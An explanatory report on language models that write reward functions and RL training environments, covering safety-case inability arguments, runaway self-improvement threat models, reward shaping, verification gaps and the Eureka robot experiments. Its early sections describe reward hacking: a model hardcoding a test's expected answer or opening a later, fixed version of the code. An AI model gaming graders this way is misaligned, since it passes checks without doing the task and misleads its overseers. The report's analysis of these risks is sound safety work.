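# Language models that write reward functions and training environments: how much they improve other models and how much skill it takes

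## Reward functions, training environments and the claim that a model cannot improve its successor

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it does. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Companies have used the method heavily since 2024, when OpenAI trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and have since extended it to office software, web browsing and long programming jobs. This training requires a large supply of tasks, simulated workplaces and scoring methods, much of which language models now write.

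A model that cannot do AI research might still set off a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, if writing reward functions and training environments takes much less skill than research and still makes the next model much better. This would weaken an argument developers sometimes make, that a model is safe in this respect because it cannot do AI research.

### How a score changes a model

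A developer can build a training environment from a small calendar program that gives February 28 days in every year. The developer saves the buggy code along with thirty-one tests. Thirty already pass, and one, which checks the length of February 2024, fails. The model receives a short instruction to repair the program, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. When it stops, a script runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

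Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The training software then changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the steps in the two successes more likely and the steps in the six failures less likely, in proportion to those differences. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the scores. One task changes the weights very little, but over thousands of tasks the changes add up to habits, such as running the tests before stopping, that carry over to new problems.

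Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, use a bug repair of this kind to explain the vocabulary. The *environment* is the setting in which the model acts: the actions it can take and what they change, here the saved code, the operating system and the commands. A *task* is one problem set in an environment, with its instructions and starting state. The *grader* is the test, program or judging model that scores an attempt. Some people use "environment" for a single package with one task, while others mean a whole collection.

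The *reward function* is the code or rule that scores what the model did, and training pushes that score up. In the calendar example, the reward is just the grader's verdict, though a developer could subtract a little for every file the model changed unnecessarily. Robots usually have no tests to pass, so their reward functions are formulas over movement, such as forward speed minus energy used. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model wrote such formulas.

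The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that the grader accepts, here 2 in 8, or 25%. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, the model learns nothing from the task, because every score equals the average and the software has nothing to reinforce. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At around 70%, a developer might drop the task and move to harder ones. Developers therefore have to keep finding new tasks as the model improves if they want to continue training it.

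*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing what the task's author wanted. In the calendar program, a model could add a line that returns 29 for the year 2024 and leave every other leap year wrong. All thirty-one tests would pass, and training would make the trick more likely next time. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain said a model may also look up the solution or, if the developer carelessly left in the code's full history, open a later version where somebody had already fixed the bug. They named resistance to hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

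The *training signal* consists of the environments, tasks, rewards and graders that determine what training reinforces. The *author model* is the language model that writes this signal, and the *trainee* is the model or robot controller that learns from it. A *successor* is a trainee meant to replace or surpass the author model.

### The inability argument and its gap

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) classified the arguments that a safety case could use. The simplest is the inability argument, that the system could not cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. To support this argument, a red team (people who think like attackers) lists the ways the system could cause the harm and designs tests that a system would have to pass before it could carry them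 out. The developer then shows that the system fails those tests even after being trained to pass them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the same form of argument for a frontier system of its day, as a list of capability red lines that the system has not crossed.

Applied to runaway self-improvement, the argument goes as follows:

1. Runaway misaligned self-improvement needs a model that can automate AI research.
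2. This model cannot automate AI research.
3. So this model cannot cause runaway misaligned self-improvement.

"Misaligned" means that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The process runs away when each generation is better than the last at building the next. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, warned of a burst of gains that could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure for the most acute case, in which automated research compounds into something like a 10³- to 10¹⁰-fold effective increase in scale within a year.

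Companies reason this way. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic warned that models with dangerous goals could do unbounded harm while heavily automating research and development. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate that work fully, and rated the risk very low because of the model's limits. In its August report, which covered stronger models, Anthropic still held that they could not substitute for its whole research staff.

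The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. Most of the evidence in the February report was for the claim that the model cannot automate research. The claim that nothing less would suffice was closer to an assumption, and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, disputed it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still set the overall direction. That would not be full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on outside evidence to reach that conclusion.

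Writing training tasks and graders may be an even narrower skill. Suppose a company has a training recipe that works and staff who run it unchanged, so its next model is limited by the supply of good tasks. A model that could never plan a research programme might still write ten thousand decent tasks with sound graders. Training on them would make the successor better at programming, and perhaps therefore better at writing tasks. The process could then repeat without any model having automated AI research.

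Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) suggests that models that generate their own training environments could bring faster-than-exponential progress, through a similar mechanism to automated AI research. But it argues that this effect probably won't show up much in overall progress. According to the post, models will help people build mediocre environments well before they can build good ones alone, so any speed-up should arrive gradually rather than start at a particular threshold.

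A defender of the inability argument could save the premise by defining AI research to include writing training signal. But then "this model cannot automate AI research" has to mean that the model can do no part of research that would be enough by itself, and comparing the model with a junior researcher does not show that. Clymer and colleagues recognized the general difficulty that a red team is unlikely to think of every route to harm, and the test tasks rule out only the routes it thought of.

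A better reply is that the skill may not be narrow. Somebody who knows accounting can set accounting tasks and recognise a right answer, but an author who doesn't know the field will write graders that reward nonsense, except in the few fields where success has a simple measure. *RSI-Forge* (2026), a project by Scale AI and two universities that turns research papers into environments, starts from the observation that hard research environments with reliable grading still depend on experts in each field. If so, a model that could write good training signal across many fields would need much of a researcher's ability, and the gap between writing training signal and doing research would be smaller.

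### Five jobs, and which of them direct research

How narrow a skill a model needs depends on which part of the work it takes over. Improving a model by reinforcement learning consists of five jobs, shown here for a developer that wants its next model to repair bugs more reliably.

| Job | Example | Does it direct research? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the skill to train | Noticing that the current model fails on bugs spread over several files, and making those the target | Yes |
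| Building tasks and environments | Packaging 5,000 programs that contain such bugs, with the tools to run them | No |
| Writing the grader or reward | Writing tests that fail before the repair and pass after it | No, if someone has already settled the aim |
| Checking quality | Reading high-scoring attempts for shortcuts, and removing tasks that nobody can solve | No, so long as it concerns single tasks |
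| Running training and deciding what to scale up | Launching the run, then choosing between ten times as many bug tasks and a different skill | Running it, no; deciding, yes |

The last column follows Anthropic's distinction between engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). By that standard, direction consists of choosing the skill and deciding what to scale up.

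It is harder to say whether writing a grader counts as setting direction. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on Claude designed and ran their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic described direction-setting as the only meaningful role that people played, so it evidently counted the rubric as direction. That seems right for an open research problem, where deciding what would count as progress is a large part of the thinking, but wrong for the calendar program, where the correct answers, such as the length of February, are already known and the grader only has to check for them.

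Even when a model wrote every task in an experiment, people may have picked the skill, discarded the model's bad graders and decided when to stop. Such an experiment is evidence about the task-writing step, but weak evidence about what a model would achieve without people choosing and checking for it.

### Measuring the gain

A *capability multiplier* is anything that raises how much a successor gains from the same compute and human work. To measure it for AI-written training signal, a developer would start two training runs from the same trainee. People write the signal for one run without the author model's help, and the author model writes as much as it can for the other. Both runs get the same number of human hours and the same compute, including whatever the author model uses up in writing. The multiplier is then

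M = (gain with AI-written signal) / (gain without it),

with both gains measured on tasks that neither run used. To take invented figures, if the trainee starts at 40% and reaches 50% on the human-written signal and 55% on the AI-written one, M is 15/10, or 1.5.

Percentage points are a poor measure of improvement near the top of a test, where the last few are the hardest to gain. A more reliable measure is how much more compute the run without AI help would need to match the run with it, which is close to how Anthropic compares successive models in its February report. Redwood Research likewise treats better methods of making training data as a multiplier on both the money spent on environments and the compute used for training.

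The work that people still do also limits the gain. Suppose building tasks and writing graders takes 60 of every 100 hours, and an author model takes over all 60. People still choose, check and decide at the old pace, so 100 hours can produce at most 100/40, or 2.5, times as much training signal. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speedup of the whole. Exceeding this limit would require handing over the checking or choosing as well.

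Published work rarely makes comparisons this careful. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better procedure for making improvements, only 4 compared the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points at a matched budget, which the paper calls a swap test. For training signal, a swap test would have an old and a new author model each write tasks for identical copies of a trainee, then compare the trained copies. A multiplier above 1 in a single round shows that the author model is useful, but a runaway loop also requires each successor to be a better author than its predecessor, by enough to keep the gains from dying away.

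The scoring, too, has to come from outside the loop. Chen and colleagues cite a study of self-play, in which a model generates its own practice problems. The model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but accuracy on hidden questions stayed about the same.

*Distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, passes on ability that already exists, but it can easily be mistaken for a multiplier. If the author model writes out the repair to the calendar program and the trainee learns to imitate it, the trainee moves toward the author's level, and the process gives no reason to expect it to go further. If the author supplies only the bug and the tests, the trainee has to find the repair itself and may learn something the author could not have shown it. Many real set-ups fall between these two cases. For instance, a strong model used as the grader passes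 on some of its own judgement with every score.

The clearest way to tell them apart is to start the trainee as a copy of the author model, or to check whether the trainee outperforms its author on tasks not used in training. A gain that passes either test is evidence against the claim that a model cannot improve its successor. The remaining questions are how large such gains are in practice and how much skill it takes to produce them.

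## Theory: when writing a training signal is easier than doing the task or the research

### Finding a reward by trial and error

A good reward function is one that, after training, leaves the trainee succeeding at what the designer wanted. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treated the search for such a function as an optimisation problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, restated it with four parts:

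- a world model, which lists the possible states and actions and says how each action changes the state
- a space of reward functions to choose from
- a learning algorithm A, which turns a reward function R into a trained policy A(R), meaning a rule for choosing actions
- a true measure of success F, which gives any policy a score

The designer wants the R that maximizes F(A(R)). In the version by Ma and colleagues, the designer can evaluate F only by training a policy, submitting it and reading the score. The designer doesn't need to know how F works or why one policy beats another.

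Singh and colleagues found cases where a different reward works better than F itself. They simulated an animal on a six-by-six grid with two boxes of food. To eat, it had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. F counted meals. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so a reward for eating gave no guidance during that period. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant to a hungry animal than a closed one, although opening an empty box adds nothing to F. Animals with this reward played with the boxes while they were empty and had already learned the way to them when food appeared. Some other rewards kept the boxes open even more of the time, but the animals then neglected to eat.

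The researchers chose the range of values from experience, then searched it almost exhaustively. So when F is quick to query, trial and error can replace much of a designer's understanding, and a language model that proposes rewards only has to do better than a grid search. But every query includes a training run. Running 54,000 of them is practical for a toy animal but not for a large language model, where a designer needs more judgement to get close to a good reward within a few tries.

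### Adding hints without changing the goal

Designers often add rewards for partial progress because success alone is too rare to learn from. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received rewards for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

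Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over a whole attempt, discounting each step:

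[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other kind of change is safe in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of changes that are safe in a particular task.

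In a corridor of ten cells, the start is in cell 1 and the exit is in cell 10. Each move earns −1 point, and γ is 1. A trainee that moves left or right at random takes 90 moves on average to find the exit, and until then every move looks equally bad. If Φ is minus the number of cells still to go, it rises from −9 at the start to 0 at the exit. With the change in Φ added to the reward, a step right earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a step left earns −1 − 1 = −2.

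| Route | Moves | Original total | Extra reward | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | 9 | −9 | +9 | 0 |
| One step back on the way | 11 | −11 | +9 | −2 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 29 | −29 | +9 | −20 |

The differences between routes are the same as before, but the trainee now gets immediate feedback on whether each step was good or bad. A careless designer might instead give 3 points for every step right and deduct nothing extra for a step left. A step right would then gain a net 2 points and a step left would lose 1, so a trainee could move back and forth between cells 4 and 5, gaining 1 point per round trip, and never leave.

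In the corridor, Φ is exactly the total reward that the best policy would earn from each cell onward. Klassen notes that this choice makes learning easy, but an author who knew that total for every state of a hard task would already know how to do the task. Rougher estimates can also help. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, the trainee had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. For a programming task, the potential could be the number of passing tests. A model that made a passing test fail and then pass again would lose a point and regain it.

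Shaping is therefore relatively safe to give to a weak author, because a poor potential function can slow training but doesn't change which policy is best. However, a real training run may stop long before it reaches the best policy, and shaping doesn't correct errors in the original reward. If a grader accepts a calendar program that returns 29 days only for February 2024, it will still accept that program after shaping.

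### Checking can be easier than doing

The usual argument that a model could grade work it cannot do is that checking an answer often takes less effort than finding one. The AI researcher Jason Wei popularized this idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and moments to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

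Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He argues that training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he adds that a benchmark that didn't meet them would be unlikely to become popular. The benchmark record therefore provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

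Unit tests are a good example of the law. To test the calendar program, an author needs to know that February had 28 days in 1900 and 2023 and 29 days in 2000 and 2024, but does not need to find the faulty line. Testing those four years would also catch a fix that handles only 2024. The author writes the tests once, and a computer can then grade thousands of attempts in seconds.

AI research often doesn't meet most of the conditions. Suppose a trainee proposes a change to a training recipe, and the grader has to decide whether the change helped. A good change might add half a point to a test score, while identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. For that gain to equal two standard errors, the grader needs 32 runs with the change and 32 without it. Eight attempts would take 288 runs, even if they all shared the same 32 comparison runs. Small models need less compute per run,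 but then somebody has to judge whether the result would hold for a large one. People may also disagree about whether a change that improves coding but makes writing worse is an improvement.

This is a serious obstacle to training a model directly on research, but less of an obstacle to using programming tasks to get around the inability argument.

Writing a grader is also harder than checking a single answer. Confirming a reported bug is easy when the report points to the line, but confirming that a program has no bugs means considering every possible input. A grader has to judge whatever the trainee produces, and training pushes the trainee towards anything the grader accepts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore sets three requirements for a verifier: its verdicts track the truth, checking an answer takes far less work than producing one, and a trainee optimised against it cannot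 systematically win reward for false answers. It argues that only formal systems such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games now meet all three, and that human raters and judging models fail the third when a model is optimised against them hard enough.

The same paper simulates using an imperfect grader to pick the highest-scoring answer from many candidates. When the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the gain in quality is half what a perfect grader would give. This figure is optimistic for training, because the simulated grader's mistakes are random, whereas a model in training learns to exploit its grader's mistakes. The paper cites experiments from 2023 in which a judging model's scores kept rising while the true quality of the answers peaked and then fell.

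### How large the gap is

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the difference between generating and verifying a precise definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f generates. A model g then checks them and keeps those it judges correct. The *generation-verification gap* is

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after g's filtering) − J(f).

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the checker keeps 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so the share that is right rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of 24 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the checker kept right and wrong answers at the same rate. If f trains on the filtered answers, its improvement is at least the gap minus what it loses by imitating them imperfectly.

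In tests on mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that the smallest models had no useful gap for nearly all the checking methods, although they could solve some of the problems. The gap grew with better checkers and shrank with better generators, since a strong generator leaves a given checker less to correct. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, also describes the gap as varying with the difficulty of the problem and the ability of both models, and reports that models tend to favor their own answers.

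A model can nevertheless be much better at checking answers than at producing them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a correct route. They also prove that a model can become a reliable checker while its chance of producing a right answer rises by no more than a constant factor. But their model learned from correctly labelled examples, which are easy to get for Hamiltonian cycles, because a few lines of code can check a route, and much harder to get for research proposals.

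Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a similar pattern for knowledge of facts in *The Future of Facts*. They taught invented facts to eight open models, which could recognise a right answer before they could give it. When the researchers later changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A grader with this fault would reward out-of-date work. The paper distinguishes facts from computation, where answers can be checked definitively, and from taste, where a model may prefer better writing than it can produce but nobody can objectively measure whether its preference is right.

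### When a task teaches anything

With GRPO, even a perfect grader teaches the trainee nothing when every attempt gets the same score. If the trainee has pass rate p and makes G independent attempts, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

the chance that all succeed plus the chance that all fail.

| Pass rate | Wasted groups, 8 attempts | Wasted groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
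| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 27% |

With eight attempts, most of the compute spent on a task with a 2% pass rate would be wasted, which helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128 attempts.

If half the tasks are trivial and half are impossible, the average pass rate is 50% but the trainee learns nothing. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, in a model trained on school mathematics with four attempts per problem. A group of four attempts is useless for training if all of them pass or all of them fail. The model's average pass rate was about 25%, and if every problem had that pass rate, 32% of groups would be useless. In one training run the figure was 69%, because the model almost always failed some problems and almost always solved others.

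The waste comes partly from comparing attempts with their own group's average. Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed scale, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which lets a trainee learn from a group that fails entirely. With four attempts per problem, accuracy after training was 73.8% with the fixed scale and 28.4% with the usual method. With eight attempts, the difference was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%. The fixed scale still helps little on tasks that the trainee almost never solves, because the average update from a failed group depends on how much a small change to the weights would alter the pass rate, which is close to zero for such tasks.

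The pass rate also affects how much a trainee can learn from a group with mixed results. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that this amount is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores, p(1 − p), which is largest at a 50% pass rate. A task with a 2% pass rate provides about 8% of the maximum. GRPO narrows this difference by dividing by the standard deviation. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's update size is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), so the same task gets 28% of the maximum.

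An author model therefore has to write tasks near the limit of the trainee's ability, which shifts as the trainee improves. Simple incentives don't achieve this. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, an author rewarded only when the trainee fails will drift towards unsolvable tasks, and one rewarded only when the trainee succeeds will drift towards trivial ones.

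Without help, models also often write tasks of the wrong difficulty. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a small model write programming puzzles and counted those that a second model, the trainee, solved in one to three of eight attempts. Only 10.1% of the puzzles met this target for a trainee with three billion parameters, and 5.3% for one with seven billion. Measuring pass rates through repeated attempts is slow, since one attempt at a software repair can take tens of minutes. The researchers instead trained a small classifier to predict whether a puzzle would meet the target from a language model's internal activity as it read the puzzle. They then rewarded the puzzle-writing model for puzzles the classifier rated likely to meet the target, which raised the shares to 20.0% and 12.6%.

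Giving the model that writes the tasks feedback on the trainee's performance also works. In *Trace2World* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps, about 76% of tasks produced a usable spread of scores when the task writer had this feedback, compared with 44 to 48% when it did not. Setting the right difficulty therefore seems to require measurement more than insight, which supports the view that a model can write tasks without a researcher's skill. But a pass rate doesn't show whether the grader is correct. If 30% of attempts pass by exploiting a faulty test, the task's difficulty looks ideal, but training on it teaches the trainee to cheat.

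### Gains over repeated rounds

Suppose a model writes tasks, a successor trains on them, and the successor writes the next set. Let the first round bring a gain g, and let each later gain be r times the one before. The total is

g + gr + gr² + gr³ + …

Multiplying this total by r and subtracting the result from the original leaves only g, so the total levels off at g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. It grows without bound when r is 1 or more.

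Let the gains be doublings of effective compute, where one doubling means that the successor performs as well as if it had trained with twice the compute. If the first round brings one doubling, the totals are:

| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.5 | 10 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 | no bound |

With r = 0.5, the loop increases effective compute at most fourfold. With r = 1, ten rounds increase it 1,024-fold, which is about the low end of Anthropic's figure for runaway research. The length of each round also matters, because reaching that figure within a year would require rounds of about five weeks.

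The kind of capability multiplier described earlier raises g but may leave r unchanged. If AI-written tasks make every gain 1.5 times as large, the limit for r = 0.5 rises from two doublings to three, and the process still levels off. But a value of r below 1 does not rule out danger. At r = 0.9, the limit is ten doublings even without the multiplier, again about a thousandfold. It would be hard to tell r = 0.9 from r = 1 early on, because after three rounds the totals are 2.71 and 3 doublings, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could hide.

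The value of r may not stay constant. It rises if a better model writes much better tasks, and falls as the easy improvements run out. Work on the generation-verification gap gives a reason to expect r to fall if the checker doesn't improve as fast as the generator, because a stronger generator makes fewer mistakes that the checker can catch. Song and colleagues found that when models repeatedly trained on answers they had checked themselves, the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, whatever the size of the model. The gap may not shrink this way in a loop whose graders run programs or check proofs instead of relying on the model's own judgment.

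### Who measures success, and who can grade a stronger model

The theory takes the true measure of success, F, as given. For the animal in the grid, F was the number of meals, and for a robot it might be the distance walked. Developers have no such simple measure of whether one language model is a better successor than another. Someone has to choose the tests and decide how much weight to give coding relative to biology or honesty, for example, and that choice is part of directing research. If the author model made that choice and also wrote the tasks, a mistake in F could pass from one generation to the next with nothing outside the loop to expose it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the field's central constraints.

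The theory also doesn't settle how far beyond its own ability an author can grade work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* states that a model cannot improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good answers from bad. The model could still surpass the author, because a model can be much better at judging answers than at producing them, as the model with the Hamiltonian cycles was. But the claim implies a ceiling wherever the grade depends on a model's judgement.

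An author can sometimes avoid relying on its judgement by starting from the answer. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, ask for the factors, and check a reply by multiplication without being able to factor the number. The same approach is more useful in software. In part of their work, Wolf and colleagues had a model insert bugs into working programs that already had tests. The model did not need to know how to find the bugs because it had put them there, and the existing tests could grade the repairs. Such tasks can be harder to solve than to write, so the trainee may learn to do something the author could not. But an author can write them only where it can work backwards from an answer. Planted bugs may also differ from the ones programmers make by accident, and how much skill at repairing one kind transfers to the other cannot be predicted from theory.

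## Experiments in which language models write rewards for simulated robots

Simulated robots offer the easiest test of whether a language model can write a useful reward. Success usually has a one-line definition, such as how fast the robot ran or whether a cabinet door is open, and training a controller in a simulator takes little compute. A designer can therefore query the success measure F hundreds of times. Eureka, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, automated the whole cycle in 2023, and most later systems use some version of its loop.

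### How Eureka searches for a reward

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short description of the task, general advice on writing reward code, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can sense. They left out the reward that human researchers had written. The search then went as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each without seeing the others.
2. The software trains a new controller on each reward that runs without errors, then measures the controller's success.
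3. It picks the reward whose controller did best and summarizes that training run in text. The summary lists the success measure and the value of each part of the reward at regular points during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this reward and its summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

Each search consisted of five rounds of 16 training runs. The researchers ran five separate searches per task and reported the best, so each task took 400 training runs, or slightly fewer when some of the code crashed. All 29 tasks could take 11,600 runs. A search took up to a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so one task could occupy the machine for five days.

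The prompt also included advice on interpreting the summary. If success stayed near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any part of the reward that hardly changed during training, and rescale any part that was much larger than the others. People wrote this advice, so some of the skill in Eureka's revisions came from them.

### Two rewards and their revisions

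In one task, a simulated five-fingered hand turns an object to a series of target orientations, and F counts consecutive successes. GPT-4 expressed the mismatch between the object's orientation and the target as a number d, which is 0 when they match. Its whole reward was

R = e^(−20d).

The controller trained on this reward scored 9.29. GPT-4 read the summary, judged the reward mostly adequate, and added a penalty for large rotation speeds to keep the spinning stable. If ω is the object's rotation speed, the new reward was

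R = e^(−20d) − P, where P = e^(−10(ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, and 0 otherwise.

The score rose to 10.43, but the penalty GPT-4 wrote to discourage excessive speed can encourage it. The penalty subtracts 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5, and almost nothing at 6, so a hand that slightly exceeds the limit can avoid nearly all of it by spinning the object faster.

The higher score may also be due to luck, since each score came from a single training run. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran Eureka on this task with newer models. Repeated training on the same final reward gave scores with a standard deviation of about 1, nearly as large as the supposed improvement.

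A revision for a running humanoid made more sense. The reward was e^v + e^h, where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. During training the speed term grew from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed close to 3.3. GPT-4 identified the height term as having little effect. It changed the terms to e^(v/5) and e^(h/10), which brought them much closer in size, and added a penalty for energetic movements. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, again with one run each. GPT-4 had interpreted the statistics correctly, though the prompt had recommended the repair.

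### Eureka's results on 29 tasks

The 29 tasks came from two public benchmarks and involved 10 kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came from Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid body. The other 20 came from a benchmark called Dexterity and required two robot hands to do things like open scissors or pour from a kettle. The human baseline was the reward function that came with each task, written by the researchers who designed the task.

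Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. The total is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the paper's headline claim that Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of tasks seems to count ties as wins.

The paper also reports an average normalized improvement of 52%. The normalized score is

(score with AI-written reward − score with F as reward) / (score with human reward − score with F as reward).

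A score of 1 means the AI-written reward worked as well as the human one, so the average was about 1.52. The score has the same form as the capability multiplier M, with gains measured from a controller trained directly on the success measure. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few were extreme. For example, one reward scored 11.98 on the cabinet-opening task.

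However, this is not a fair estimate of M, because the two sides did not have equal budgets. GPT-4 had up to 400 training runs to find a reward that maximized F, and the final comparison also used F. The benchmarks' designers each supplied one finished reward, and they may have cared about things that F leaves out, such as smooth movement. On the other hand, researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

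Most of GPT-4's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so it was not simply reproducing rewards from its training data. A few correlated negatively with the human rewards but worked better. GPT-4 also improved the human reward for the kettle task, raising success from 11% to 91% in one round of revision. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter for a task but are worse at combining them into a reward.

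Two ablations (tests that remove one part of a system) showed that the feedback improved the results. Writing 32 rewards at once gave worse results on both benchmarks than writing two rounds of 16, with the same number of training runs. When the summary contained only the success score, the average normalized score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complicated robots.

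The best-known demonstration was a simulated hand that spins a pen between its fingers. Ma and colleagues first used Eureka to find a reward for turning a pen to random orientations and trained a controller with it. They then continued training with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting controller spun the pen many times in a row. Controllers trained only on the first stage, or on the spin from the start, could not complete a single spin. GPT-4 wrote the reward, but people decided to split the task into two stages.

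People also supplied the simulator, the success measure, the tuned learning algorithm and the task description. GPT-4 wrote the reward code, which researchers usually write by trial and error. In a survey Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards this way, and 89% said their rewards were not optimal.

Two other early systems extended the idea. Text2Reward also had a language model write reward code, but people could watch the robot and describe what was wrong. DrEureka addressed a different problem, that controllers trained in a simulator often fail on real robots. A common remedy is to vary properties such as friction and mass during training, so that the controller learns to cope with the differences. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), DrEureka had the language model automate this step too. *A Survey of Robot-Learning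 Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists DrEureka as tested on real robots and Text2Reward as tested in simulation.

### Better searches: RF-Agent and MLREF

Eureka keeps only the best reward from the latest round, so it can lose a good idea after one bad round. RF-Agent stores every reward it has tried in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. It chooses which reward to revise next by balancing those that led to good results against those it has explored little. It then prompts the language model for a particular kind of revision, such as changing the coefficients, combining parts of several good rewards or trying something entirely different.

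Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks, giving each method 80 training runs per Isaac task and 512 per two-handed task. On four consumer GPUs, an Isaac task took 9 hours on average and a two-handed task took 40. The language model cost only about 32 cents for the whole search on a task in which a four-legged "ant" learns to run. Gao and colleagues name the repeated training as the main limitation, and RF-Agent does not reduce it.

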